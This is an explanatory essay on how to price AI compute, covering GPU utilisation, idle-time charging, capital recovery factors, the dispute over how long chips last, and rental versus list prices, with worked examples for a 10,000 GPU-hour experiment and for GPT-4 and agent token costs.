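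A chip can be allocated every hour of the week and still compute at a fraction of its peak, because it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or other chips. At full speed, Beam's training reached 21% of the chips' theoretical peak. ByteDance's MegaScale system reached 55.2% on 12,288 chips.

The usual monitoring tool, Nvidia's nvidia-smi, hides this difference because it reports the share of time in which anything is running on a chip. Sheinberg and colleagues point out that a job using one of the 108 processing units on Nvidia's A100 chip can show 100%. They found that an average of 29% of units were active across the Princeton cluster. Meanwhile, jobs that needed more than one chip waited in the queue for a median of two days.

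Slow computation makes a run longer, so the allocated hours already include it and it doesn't belong in the cost of an hour. When Reflection AI's engineers replaced one software component, each training step took 10% less time. The run needed fewer GPU-hours, but each hour cost about the same. Restarts, repeated work and start-up also lengthen the run, so the scheduler's count of allocated hours includes them too.

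No job's allocated hours include spare machines, repairs or gaps between jobs, so the owner has to recover their cost by charging more for each allocated hour.

### The rule for charging idle time

The usual rule is:

*paid hours = used hours ÷ utilisation*

If "used" means allocated, utilisation must be the share of available hours that the scheduler allocated to jobs. The table applies the rule to the 10,000 GPU-hour experiment.

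| Share of hours allocated | Paid hours | Idle hours charged to the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11,111 | 1,111 |
| 70% | 14,286 | 4,286 |
| 50% | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| 30% | 33,333 | 23,333 |

The number of hours charged grows faster as utilisation falls. Going from 90% to 70% adds about 3,200 hours, and going from 50% to 30% adds about 13,300. A rough estimate of utilisation is good enough for a busy cluster, but on a quiet one a small error changes the cost a lot. The extra hours add fixed costs but little electricity, so halving utilisation slightly less than doubles the experiment's dollar cost.

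The most common mistake is to use the wrong kind of utilisation. Putting Princeton's 29% into the formula would make the experiment appear to need 34,500 paid hours. That figure is too high because other jobs held many of the underused chips, and those jobs' allocated hours already cover that time.

Another easy mistake is to count the same loss twice. Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 allocated hours were productive, and the cluster is 70% allocated. Dividing 10,000 by 70% gives 14,286 paid hours, as does dividing 8,000 by both 80% and 70%. Dividing 10,000 by both gives 17,857, which counts the restarts twice.

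Utilisation should be averaged over a long period, preferably a year, since a single week may include a deadline or a holiday. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026) proposes a rolling seven-day measure, which helps an operator find idle machines but is too short for setting a charge. Surveys are a poor substitute for measurement. In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 81% of businesses running AI in production said their GPUs sat idle at least half the time, but "idle" could mean unallocated, or allocated but inactive.

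### Who should bear the idle time

One option is to charge no experiment for idle hours. That is right when a lab is deciding whether to run one more job on idle machines, but if every experiment leaves the idle hours out, the experiments' costs add up to less than the lab spends.

One option is to spread the idle hours across the whole laboratory, as in the formula. The teams' costs then add up to the total, but each team's cost depends on how much the others use the cluster. Suppose one team uses 50% of a cluster's hours and another uses 20%. The first team's 10,000 GPU-hour experiment is charged for 14,286 paid hours (10,000 / 0.7). If the second team leaves, the same experiment is charged for 20,000. The first team might then run fewer experiments to save money, which would leave even more of the cluster idle.

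The lab can also charge idle time to the job that caused it. Suppose the scheduler empties a 1,000-GPU cluster for one experiment, and the GPUs wait for an average of three hours. That experiment caused 3,000 idle GPU-hours, and a team that could have run it in smaller pieces should know this. Likewise, if a cluster was bought mainly for one large project, the lab can charge its idle time to that project. Uptime Institute's *How AI training choices affect infrastructure costs* (2026) notes that idle time between training runs raises the effective cost of each run.

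A lab calculating full cost should probably charge each job for the idle time it clearly caused and spread the rest across all jobs. It has to subtract the directly charged hours from the shared pool, or it will charge for them twice. Few labs record why their chips were idle, so in practice most can only charge for idle time at the average rate.

### Signs that a figure counts only used hours

Published figures rarely state which hours they cover, but several things suggest that idle time is missing:

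- The source gives a number of chips and a running time but no utilisation. The hours are then probably the scheduler's allocated hours.
- The hours equal the number of training steps multiplied by the time per step. This leaves out restarts and repeated work as well as idle time.
- The hours fall short of the number of chips multiplied by the days between the start and end of training. Beam's productive hours amount to only 16.9 days on 6,144 chips, but the run took 21.9 days.
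- Someone estimated the hours by dividing the total computation or energy by the chip's rated maximum. Real chips run below it, so the true number of hours is higher.
- The hourly price assumes that the chip works every hour of its life.
- The run used thousands of chips for weeks, and the source mentions no crashes.

A team that rents machines and returns them as soon as a job ends can use its allocated hours without dividing by utilisation, because the provider's price already has to cover the hours when nobody rents its chips. If the team keeps the machines between jobs, it pays for those idle hours and should count them.

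## Pricing an hour on hardware you own

A lab that rents chips can read the price of an hour off its bill. A lab that owns them has paid most of the money before its first experiment starts, so it has to calculate the hourly price itself. The calculation has six steps:

1. List the capital, meaning everything the lab had to buy before it could run a job, and divide the total by the number of GPUs.
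2. Choose how many years each part will last, and choose a discount rate, which is the yearly return that the money could have earned elsewhere.
3. Turn each purchase price into a yearly charge.
4. Divide the yearly charges by the hours in a year when the chips are available.
5. Divide again by utilisation, here the share of those hours that the scheduler allocates to jobs.
6. Add the electricity that a GPU uses in an hour of work.

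In one line:

*cost per GPU-hour = yearly charges ÷ available hours ÷ utilisation + power × PUE × electricity price*

The formula divides only the capital by utilisation, because idle hours use little electricity.

### Listing the capital

The lab should list the equipment (chips, servers and network) separately from the building with its cooling and grid connection, because a building outlasts several generations of chips. A lab that rents data centre space can list its rent in place of the building cost.

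The worked example uses round, illustrative prices of $40,000 per GPU for servers and network, and $18,000 per GPU for the building and power supply. Someone who knows only the chip's price can estimate the cost of the other equipment. Cottier and colleagues compared the prices of complete eight-GPU servers with the prices of their chips for three generations of Nvidia hardware, and found ratios between 1.54 and 1.69. For other chips, they multiplied the chip's price by 1.64 to get the server's cost, then by 1.23 to add the network. By this rule, a $20,000 chip needs about $20,000 of other equipment. The three chips went on sale between 2016 and 2020, and servers have changed a lot since then, so a supplier's quotation is much better if the lab can get one.

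### The capital recovery factor

Dividing $40,000 by a life of 5.5 years gives about $7,300 a year, but this leaves out the cost of the money. A lab that borrows pays interest, and a lab that spends its own money gives up what that money could have earned. The capital recovery factor is the fraction of the purchase price to charge each year so that the charges repay both the price and the cost of finance by the end of the asset's life:

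*capital recovery factor = r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)*

Here *r* is the discount rate and *n* is the life in years.

The formula follows from the fact that money due later is worth less today. A payment of *A* due in one year is worth *A*/(1 + *r*) now, because that sum would grow to *A* within the year. A payment due in two years is worth *A*/(1 + *r*)², and so on. Together, *n* yearly payments are worth *A* × (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)/*r* today. For this total to equal the purchase price, each payment must be the price multiplied by the capital recovery factor.

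A small loan works the same way. If a lab borrows $1,000 for two years at 10%, the factor is 0.576, so the lab pays $576 at the end of each year. After one year it owes $1,100, pays $576 and still owes $524. That debt grows to $576 over the second year, and the second payment clears it.

When the discount rate is close to zero, the factor is close to 1/*n*, so the yearly cost is roughly the price divided by the number of years. For an asset that lasts forever, the factor equals the discount rate. Epoch AI treats land this way in its data-centre model. Land doesn't wear out, so its yearly cost is the return the money tied up in it could have earned.

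Each year, Epoch AI's model charges 0.24 of the upfront cost of servers and network and 0.13 of the upfront cost of the building. Its discount rate is the average return that lenders and shareholders expect from companies in the computer services industry. A rate of 9.5%, with a life of 5.5 years for the equipment and 15 years for the building, reproduces both factors, though other combinations come close. Spreading the upfront cost evenly over the same lives, with no finance charge, would give 0.18 and 0.07. Finance therefore accounts for about a quarter of the yearly charge for equipment and about half of the charge for the building.

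### The 10,000 GPU-hour experiment

The running example combines the illustrative prices with Epoch AI's factors, its PUE of 1.14 and its electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. Each GPU, with its share of the server and network, draws 1.3 kilowatts (kW) on average.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment, per year | $40,000 × 0.24 | $9,600 |
| Building and power supply, per year | $18,000 × 0.13 | $2,340 |
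| Capital, per available hour | $11,940 ÷ 8,760 | $1.36 |
| Electricity, per hour | 1.3 × 1.14 × $0.0834 | $0.12 |
| Full cost per hour, cluster always in use | $1.363 + $0.124 | $1.49 |
| Full cost per hour, cluster in use half the time | $1.363 ÷ 0.5 + $0.124 | $2.85 |

For 10,000 GPU-hours, these prices give the three figures in the opening example: about $1,200, $14,900 and $28,500.

A year has 8,760 hours, but a cluster that is down for repairs 5% of the time is available for 8,322. Dividing by 8,322 instead of 8,760 raises the hourly capital charge from $1.36 to $1.43. Either number is fine as long as the lab measures utilisation against the same one. If the lab divides by 8,322 and also counts repair time as unused hours in its utilisation, it counts the downtime twice.

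The power figure should be what the equipment draws while it works, which is below its rated maximum. Cottier and colleagues put the average at 75% of the maximum for GPUs and 43% for Google's TPUs, so a GPU whose share of the server is rated at 1.73 kW would draw about 1.3 kW. The total also depends on how much extra power the building uses, which PUE measures. According to Epoch AI, the PUE of 1.14 was the 2023 average for specialised AI data centres in the United States, while the average for all US data centres was 1.43. At a PUE of 1.43, the experiment's electricity would cost about $1,550 instead of $1,240.

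With the same asset lives, tripling the discount rate from 5% to 15% raises the full cost on a busy cluster by only about 36%, from about $12,900 to about $17,500. Many informal estimates in effect leave out financing costs, which lowers the figure to $10,900.

The example also leaves out maintenance, staff and tax, which Epoch AI includes in its model. A lab can add them to the yearly charges before dividing by the hours. For example, an administrator who costs $150,000 a year adds about 2 cents to each available chip-hour on a 1,000-chip cluster, but about 27 cents on a 64-chip cluster, which is more than twice the cost of the power.

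### What a whole data centre costs per year

Epoch AI used the same kind of calculation to estimate that a typical 1 GW site in the US costs $8.5 billion a year, of which electricity is only about $0.6 billion. The site costs about $13 billion a year if the equipment lasts three years and about $7 billion if it lasts seven, a $6 billion difference that is about ten times the cost of electricity.

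An earlier version of Epoch AI's model gave $10.8 million per MW instead of $8.5 million. It was based on a 100 MW site and an older type of server, and Epoch AI has since found newer estimates for some of the inputs. Anyone taking an hourly price from a model like this should check which chips it covers.

The yearly figure is separate from the cost of building a site, which Van Nieuwerburgh estimated in September 2026 at $41 billion for a 1 GW campus. Multiplying the parts of that sum by Epoch AI's factors gives a yearly charge of about $8.4 billion. This is almost the same as Epoch AI's total, but it leaves out electricity, staff, maintenance and tax. It also covers less computing equipment, because Van Nieuwerburgh's gigawatt includes the power for cooling. For a site with 1 GW of computing equipment, Van Nieuwerburgh's prices imply about $10.7 billion a year for capital and electricity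 alone, roughly a quarter more than Epoch AI's total for all costs.

Other estimates of the building cost vary more widely. The Daily Star's *AI dreams crash into stark $7tn reality* cites $36 billion per GW from Bernstein analysts and $60 billion to $80 billion from Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips. The estimates may differ partly because they include different things.

Both models also imply a rough price per GPU-hour. Van Nieuwerburgh's 200 MW campus holds about 1,170 racks of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips, or about 84,000 GPUs. Each GPU requires roughly $66,000 of equipment and $31,000 of building and power supply. With Epoch AI's factors, this capital comes to $2.28 per available hour, two-thirds more than in the running example. Electricity at full power adds about 20 cents. Epoch AI's site uses a slightly older rack. If that rack draws the same 142 kW as Van Nieuwerburgh's,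 the site holds about 507,000 GPUs, and the $8.5 billion comes to about $1.91 per available hour.

A lab with recent chips should therefore expect to pay more per hour than the $1.49 in the example, but it may pay less per experiment because a newer chip does the same work in fewer hours.

### Charging a run for the value its hardware loses

A capital recovery factor gives the same charge every year, although a chip is worth much more in its first year than in its fifth. In 2024, Cottier and colleagues estimated what companies had spent on their largest training runs, including GPT-4's, by instead charging each run for the value its hardware lost during the run.

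They assumed that hardware loses 0.14 orders of magnitude of value a year. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and 10^0.14 is about 1.38. This is the rate at which GPUs had been improving: each year, a dollar bought about 38% more computation. A year-old chip is then worth 1/1.38 of its original price, or about 72%. The value at the start of a run is:

*start value = purchase price × 10^(−0.14 × age in years)*

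Age here runs from the date when the chip became available, with 90 days added for GPUs to reach their buyers. A company that buys a two-year-old design therefore starts with hardware that the formula has already marked down. The charge for the run is:

*charge = start value × (GPU-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10*

The last two terms multiply to about 0.32, so a run that occupies one GPU for a whole year is charged 32% of the GPU's start value. This is an approximation. The exact loss is 28%, because the value falls more slowly as the year goes on. Cottier and colleagues accepted the error because outsiders can usually estimate a run's GPU-hours but often can't find out how long it lasted or how many chips it used. For the 10,000 GPU-hour experiment, the error is about 2% if the team uses eight chips for 52 days, and close to zero if it uses 1,000 chips for ten hours.

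Companies usually report straight-line depreciation, which charges the same share of the purchase price every year. With a five-year depreciation period, it would charge the experiment about $9,100 for the $40,000-per-GPU equipment, whatever its age. The value-loss method charges about $14,700 if the chips are new, $10,700 if they are a year old, $7,700 at two years and $4,100 at four. Its charge is higher than the straight-line charge for about the first 18 months and lower after that.

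Charging less for older chips is useful inside a lab because it gives teams a reason to move less urgent jobs to them, which frees the new chips for work that needs them. If the charge stays the same as chips age, teams will probably all ask for the newest machines.

The method does not recover all of a lab's costs. After five years the charges add up to 80% of the purchase price, so the lab has to sell the equipment for the other 20% to break even. The formula also leaves out interest, buildings and maintenance. Unless the user divides by utilisation, it also omits the value that chips lose while idle.

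Cottier and colleagues compared their method with the few public records of actual spending. The log of Meta's OPT-175B model recorded a cost of about $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million for the run, while their method gave $0.7 million. They suggested that the cluster's true hourly rate was higher than they had assumed, or that the figure in the log was only approximate. They considered such estimates accurate only to within a factor of three or four for models trained on GPUs, mainly because chip prices and the number of GPU-hours are so uncertain.

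The rate of 0.14 measures progress at only one level of numerical precision. Chips have also gained speed by using shorter, less precise numbers, and counting that gain would raise the rate. The rate also assumes smooth progress, but hardware improves in jumps when a new generation comes out. Finally, the method values a chip at the cost of buying the same computation new, which fails when buyers can't get new chips. In late 2026, rents for some older chips were rising.

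### The dispute over how long AI chips last

The life of the equipment affects the cost of an experiment more than the discount rate or the price of electricity. The table uses the running example with a 9.5% discount rate and varies only the life of the servers and network.

| Life of the equipment | Yearly factor | Full cost, cluster always in use | Full cost, cluster in use half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
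| 3 years | 0.399 | $22,100 | $43,000 |
| 4 years | 0.312 | $18,200 | $35,100 |
| 5 years | 0.260 | $15,800 | $30,300 |
| 5.5 years (running example) | 0.240 | $14,900 | $28,500 |
| 6 years | 0.226 | $14,200 | $27,200 |
| 7 years | 0.202 | $13,100 | $25,000 |

A company that buys a server spreads the cost over its useful life, the period for which the company expects to use it. A longer useful life lowers the yearly expense and raises reported profit, so investors have argued since late 2025 about the useful lives that the largest technology companies assume.

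The large cloud companies have lengthened the depreciation lives of their servers several times. According to theCUBE Research, Amazon depreciated its servers over three years until 2019 and over six by 2024, while Alphabet and Microsoft went from four years to six in 2023. Oracle moved from five years to six at the start of its 2025 fiscal year, according to a filing quoted by Behind the Balance Sheet. Companies don't use one life for all their equipment, and Microsoft's accounts, quoted in Hudson Labs' *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years*, give a range of two to six years for servers and network equipment.

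In 2025, Amazon and Meta changed their estimates of server useful life in opposite directions. Hudson Labs compiles the disclosed effects in *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* and in a comparison of the two companies.

| Company and date | Change in useful life | Effect on that year's depreciation |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, January 2022 | Servers from 4 to 5 years, network from 5 to 6 | $3.6 billion lower |
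| Amazon, January 2024 | Servers from 5 to 6 years | $3.2 billion lower |
| Amazon, January 2025 | Some servers and network equipment from 6 to 5 years | $1.4 billion higher |
| Meta, 2025 | Most servers and network equipment extended to 5.5 years | $2.9 billion lower |

Amazon attributed its 2025 cut in estimated server life to the "increased pace of technology development", particularly in AI. Meta, which was buying AI hardware in the same market, lengthened its estimate.

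Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crisis, thinks that depreciating hardware over long lives overstates profits. He argues that Nvidia releases a new generation of chips every 12 to 18 months, which shortens the economic life of the previous one. In November 2025 he estimated that five companies would understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. The National Law Review explains that this figure is the effect of replacing the companies' depreciation schedules with a cycle of two to three years. *The Useful Life Question* names the companies as Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle, and reports Burry's estimate that the long lives would overstate Oracle's 2028 earnings by 26.9% and Meta's by 20.8%.

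If chips were worthless after two or three years, the 10,000 GPU-hour experiment would cost between $22,100 and $30,000 on a busy cluster. But Burry's claim is narrower. Duprey (2026) points out in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* that it concerns reported earnings, and that older GPUs could keep some commercial value even if Burry is right.

According to Fortune (2026), the financial writer Brightman considers an asset obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its purchase cost, running costs and cost of capital, and argues that AI hardware reaches this point well before the five or six years in the accounts. This test is useful for judging whether the chip was a good investment, but it is a poor guide to how long the owner will use it, because the purchase price is a sunk cost once the chip is in place. An owner gains by keeping an old chip running as long as it earns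 more than its running costs, including the value of the power and space that newer chips could otherwise use. That value can be high at a site with no spare power.

The evidence on physical wear favours the longer lives. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, notes that Google's cloud service shut down its last P100 chips nine years after Nvidia launched them, and that Microsoft retired the V100 eight years after its launch, though neither chip had stopped working. Cards bought later may have served for less time. On one research cluster at the US supercomputing centre NCSA, technicians replaced about 0.4% of the A100 chips and 0.8% of the H100 chips each year. Zeoli argues that the often-quoted H100 failure rate of 9% a year is wrong because it comes from interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 training run, and most memory errors that interrupt a run need only a restart, not a new card.

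Nvidia replied to Burry that its customers depreciate its chips over four to six years because they see the chips stay in use that long. Nvidia has an interest in this answer, since shorter lives would make its chips more expensive to own. The rental market offers some independent support. Duprey reports that Carmen Li, who runs the price-tracking firm Silicon Data, said in November 2026 that rents for certain older chips were rising. Nvidia's finance chief had said in August that its chips were "fully utilized across every cloud we serve" and that supply would probably remain short until at least the end of the company's 2028 fiscal year.

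High rents during a shortage don't show what a chip will earn after it ends. Duprey notes that Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, could ease supply and weaken demand for older hardware. A chip that earns a lot in its third year, while new ones are scarce, might earn very little in its fifth.

Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, argues that the long lives are not unreasonable and that Amazon and Meta could both be right, because a useful life is an estimate of how long a company plans to keep its equipment, and companies have different plans. A company that replaces its servers after three years should also subtract their expected resale value from their cost, which reduces the yearly charge. Companies also have a reason to be realistic, because an estimate that proves too long leads to a visible loss later. Amazon recorded about $920 million of extra depreciation and related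 charges on equipment it decided to retire early.

Cooper sees a different problem in US accounting rules. Unlike international rules, they let a company apply one useful life to major parts of an asset that wear out at different speeds, so its depreciation may be too low in the early years. Someone costing an experiment can avoid this by giving the equipment and the building separate factors.

Zeoli agrees that six years is not too long to depreciate a GPU over, but thinks the companies' accounts still overstate profits, because a GPU earns most of its money early while the companies record the same depreciation every year. This objection supports a depreciation charge that falls over time, like the one Cottier and colleagues used.

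The argument was still continuing at the end of November 2026. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on 18 November that better software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Rajgopal replies that even if old chips still work, the accounting may be wrong and the investment may not pay. A company could depreciate its chips over a sensible period and still earn too little from them to justify the purchase.

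The useful life of buildings has caused less argument than that of equipment, and it affects the price of an hour less. In July 2026, Microsoft told investors that it would extend the useful life of its data centres and offices from 15 years to 25. In the running example, a 25-year building life would lower the hourly cost by about five cents, whereas the difference between a three-year and a six-year life for the equipment is about 79 cents.

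### Which value and which lifetime to use

People disagree partly because they value chips in different ways. Rajgopal distinguishes what the owner paid (historical cost), what the chip will earn inside the owner's business (value in use), what a buyer would pay for it today (exit value) and what it would cost to buy the same computing capability new (replacement value). Each suits a different question about an experiment.

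Historical cost, spread over the hardware's life with a capital recovery factor, measures what the lab spent, so it depends on when the lab bought its machines. If one lab paid $40,000 per GPU during a shortage and another paid $30,000 for identical equipment a year later, the same 10,000 GPU-hour experiment costs about $14,900 at the first lab and $12,100 at the second. Both figures are correct, and they differ only because the labs paid different prices for their GPUs.

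Replacement value is better for deciding whether to start a research programme that will need new machines, since the lab will pay current prices for them. Cottier and colleagues use a rough version of it. Exit value applies if the lab could sell the chips or rent them out. Value in use is the hardest to measure, because a chip's earnings also depend on software, data and staff, and outsiders can't see the company's forecasts.

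A lab should base the equipment's lifetime on its own replacement plan, not another company's accounts. If it plans to sell the equipment, it can reduce the yearly charge by the resale price multiplied by the difference between the capital recovery factor and the discount rate. Suppose the lab replaces its $40,000 equipment every three years and sells it for $16,000. The yearly charge is $40,000 × 0.399 − $16,000 × (0.399 − 0.095), or about $11,100. That is 16% more than the $9,600 for scrapping the equipment after 5.5 years. Without the resale, the three-year plan would cost 66% more.

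A lab that hasn't planned how long to keep its hardware could reasonably spread the purchase price over five or six years, and also calculate the cost over three. The evidence on wear suggests that the chips will last five or six years, and Amazon chose five for some of its equipment because of AI. The three-year figure gives the cost if Burry is right about the pace of replacement and nobody wants the old chips.

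The lab should state the hardware life it assumes beside the cost. Rajgopal points out that a company that doubles the assumed life of a chip halves its yearly expense, though nothing real has changed. Similarly, a lab that switches from three years to six lowers the full cost of its 10,000 GPU-hour experiment from $22,100 to $14,200, though it spends the same amount.

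## Using a rental price or a list price instead

A lab has to know what it paid for its hardware, how long it will keep the machines and how often they sit idle to work out their hourly price. Outsiders rarely know any of this, and a team that rents its chips has no reason to calculate it. Many papers therefore multiply GPU-hours by a rental price, as DeepSeek did when it used $2 per GPU-hour to price its training run.

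Using a rental price is quick because it already allows for utilisation and the life of the chips, so there is no need to estimate either. The H100, an AI chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2023, rented for $2.35 an hour on a one-year contract in March 2026. At that price, the 10,000 GPU-hour experiment would have cost $23,500.

The difficulty is choosing the price. When Cottier and colleagues costed training runs this way, they looked for a price for the same chip near the model's publication date, from the cloud provider the developer most likely used (Microsoft for OpenAI, for example). They collected 90 rental prices for 2015 to 2023. Someone costing an experiment today has far more prices to choose from, and they vary widely.

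### One chip at many prices

IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) reports H100 prices from $1.38 an hour on small clouds to $12.29 at the largest providers. Google Cloud listed a server with eight H100s at $88.49 an hour, or $11.06 per chip. The one-year contract price in the table comes from SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.

| H100 rental in 2026 | Price per GPU-hour | 10,000 GPU-hours |
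|---|---|---|
| Cheapest small clouds and marketplaces, July | $1.38 | $13,800 |
| One-year contract, March | $2.35 | $23,500 |
| Google Cloud, on demand | $11.06 | $110,600 |
| Most expensive large provider, on demand, July | $12.29 | $122,900 |

Much of the difference comes from how long the customer commits. On-demand customers rent by the hour and can stop at any time, so the provider charges more to cover the risk that the chips will sit idle. Reserved customers promise to pay for months or years and get a lower rate. Spot customers rent spare machines at a price that moves with demand, and the provider can usually take them back at short notice. Spot prices are normally the lowest, but in early 2026 SemiAnalysis saw customers competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for spot rentals of the B200, a newer Nvidia chip.

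Rental prices posted online are mostly on-demand prices, but according to SemiAnalysis, most rentals by value are private contracts of three months or longer. Providers change their on-demand prices only occasionally, often after contract prices have moved. A posted price can therefore be both too high and out of date.

The rental price per chip also depends on the size of the cluster and the speed of its network. In *$2 H100s*, Cheah expected in 2024 that large clusters with fast networks would still rent for $2.90 or more per chip per hour, while clusters with ordinary networks, adequate for running a finished model, would cost less. The lowest price for a single chip is therefore a poor guide to the cost of an experiment that needs 1,000 linked chips.

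Sometimes nobody can rent at the quoted price. When SemiAnalysis asked providers for 64 H100s or the slightly newer H200s in early 2026, half had sold out. A paper that multiplies GPU-hours by the market price during such a shortage gives a cost that many readers could not have matched.

### How far prices move

Cheah describes how the hourly rental price of an H100 fell from 2023 to 2024. Providers first asked about $4.70, and some startups paid more than $8 because they were rushing to train a model before their next fundraising round. SemiAnalysis has tracked one-year contracts since then.

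| Date | H100 price per hour | Kind of rental | 10,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, at the peak | Over $8 | Whatever was available | Over $80,000 |
| Early 2024 | $2.85 | Typical price at several providers | $28,500 |
| August 2024 | $1 to $2 | Small auctions, for days or weeks | $10,000 to $20,000 |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract | $17,000 |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract | $23,500 |

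The rows mix different kinds of rental, so the table somewhat exaggerates the fall in price, but the fall is still large enough to mislead a reader who compares papers. If one team priced a 10,000 GPU-hour experiment at $4.70 per GPU-hour in 2023 and another priced the same experiment at $1.50 in August 2024, the cost would appear to fall from $47,000 to $15,000 even though the method had not improved. The reader can correct for this by applying one price to both experiments, if the papers report their GPU-hours.

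Prices can also change a lot within weeks. The investor Tunguz, using an index from the data firm Ornn, reports that the price of renting a B200 rose from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later. A team that budgeted $23,100 for 10,000 hours in early March would have needed $49,500 by mid-April.

Published indexes make it easier to choose a price for a given date. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an hourly average for the H100, A100 and B200 that combines prices from clouds and marketplaces with surveys of contract prices. SemiAnalysis sells market data and helps arrange rentals, so it isn't neutral, but an index of many prices is still better than one provider's website.

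### When the rental price is not the full cost

A rental price may not cover the provider's costs, because the provider can charge only what customers will pay. Cheah estimated in 2024 that an H100 cost its owner about $50,000 to buy, install and maintain, excluding electricity. An owner who started renting it out at less than $1.65 an hour would lose money over five years, even if the chip never stood idle. Cheah assumed that the price would fall by half over that time, which gives an average of about $1.24 an hour if the decline is steady. The $50,000 comes to $1.14 an hour over five years, leaving about ten cents an hour for electricity and nothing for interest.

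By August 2024, some H100s were renting for less than this. Many of the sellers were startups with multi-year reservations for chips they no longer needed. Because they had already paid, any income was better than none, so they undercut the regular providers. A paper that used their price would have reported an hourly cost too low for any owner of new H100s to sustain.

In 2026, by contrast, a lab that had bought its own H100s earlier would probably have overstated its full cost by using the rental price. According to SemiAnalysis, some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had first agreed two or three years earlier, although the chips had aged and better ones were on sale. The rate held up because chips were scarce, not because the owners' costs had risen.

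The 2026 rental price would still be the right measure of opportunity cost for a lab that could rent its chips out.

### Long contracts resemble a mortgage

SemiAnalysis reports that AI labs account for most four- and five-year contracts. These contracts often cover 50 to 100 megawatts, or about 24,000 to 48,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. As with Anthropic's TPUs, the customer's payments repay the money borrowed to buy the machines.

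The price is in dollars per GPU-hour, as for any other rental, but the contract lasts for most of the five or six years that owners expect the chips to be useful, so the customer carries most of the risk that the hardware will lose value. The provider keeps the machines at the end, but they are old by then.

Multiplying a run's GPU-hours by the contract price gives only part of the money a lab had to commit. Cheah reports that in 2023 providers pressed startups to sign for three to five years at $4 an hour or more, with at least half of the money up front. Suppose a startup reserved 1,000 chips for three years at $4 an hour and used them for one 20-week training run. The run took 3.36 million GPU-hours, which cost $13.4 million at the contract price. If the startup then had no more use for the chips and could resell the remaining 22.9 million hours for only $2 each, it would lose another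 $45.8 million, and its decision to train the model would have cost $59.3 million. An outsider who multiplied the run's hours by the market price of $2 would estimate the cost at $6.7 million.

A long contract can also make research look too cheap. A lab that signed for a year at $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 would pay $17,000 for 10,000 GPU-hours in March 2026, when a new customer would pay $23,500. SemiAnalysis had heard of customers subletting parts of their clusters. A lab whose contract allowed subletting would forgo up to $23,500 in income by running the experiment itself.

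### Three figures for GPT-4

Cottier and colleagues' estimates for GPT-4 show how much the results of different methods can vary for a single run. The estimates use data up to the end of 2023. The rental figure in the table assumes that renting cost twice the amortised figure, which was the average ratio across the models in the study.

| Figure for GPT-4 | Amount | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
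| Purchase price of the hardware | $800 million | How much money would a competitor have needed to buy the same machines? |
| Amortised hardware plus energy | $40 million | How much did the run cost a company that would go on using the machines? |
| Rental price, at the average ratio | About $80 million | What would a company without machines have paid at public prices? |

The purchase price of the hardware used to train GPT-4 is 20 times the amortised cost of the training run. Across models, Cottier and colleagues found purchase prices between 10 and 100 times the amortised cost, depending on how long the run lasted and how much value the hardware had already lost.

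They expected the rental figure to overstate what the developers of the largest models spent, because these companies usually own their chips or have private agreements with a cloud provider. Public prices include the provider's profit, which these companies don't pay or pay at a lower rate. The $40 million figure, however, leaves out interest, the building and the data centre's staff. The full cost of GPT-4's final run was probably between the two figures.

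The choice of method matters much less for measuring growth. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training the largest models grew by a factor of 2.4 a year by the amortised method and 2.5 by the rental method, a difference small enough to be chance. If rental prices are too high by a similar factor every year, the error hardly affects the trend. Rental prices are therefore reasonable for measuring how fast costs have grown, but weak evidence of what one company paid for one model.

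### What 130 billion tokens cost

A rental price is only useful to someone who knows how many GPU-hours the work took. More and more research now comes from AI agents, programs in which a model plans and carries out a long task with little human help. Companies that publish such work often report how many tokens the agents produced but not how many GPU-hours they used, so readers tend to multiply the tokens by a list price.

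The largest example is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that the equations can lead from smooth motion to infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked in the group that found the proof, which came 88 hours after the first agents started. The work on this problem took about 130 billion output tokens, and the total was about 300 billion including the other problems that OpenAI's agents attempted at the same time.

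OpenAI did not publish a detailed cost. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that, on a call with reporters, the company's executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars". Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, estimated the computational cost at several million dollars. Neither report explains whether the company counted electricity, the full cost of the machines or the price a customer would have paid.

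Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, used the rates for GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model OpenAI was selling at the time, to estimate what a customer would pay. At $50 per million output tokens, the 300 billion tokens used for Navier–Stokes and other problems would cost $15 million, and the 130 billion used for Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also lists other rates, and the choice of rate changes the estimate fourfold.

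| GPT-6 Astra rate | Per million output tokens | Navier–Stokes, 130 billion tokens | All problems, 300 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch or flex | $25 | $3.25 million | $7.5 million |
| Standard | $50 | $6.5 million | $15 million |
| Standard, with very long prompts | $75 | $9.75 million | $22.5 million |
| Fast mode | $100 | $13 million | $30 million |

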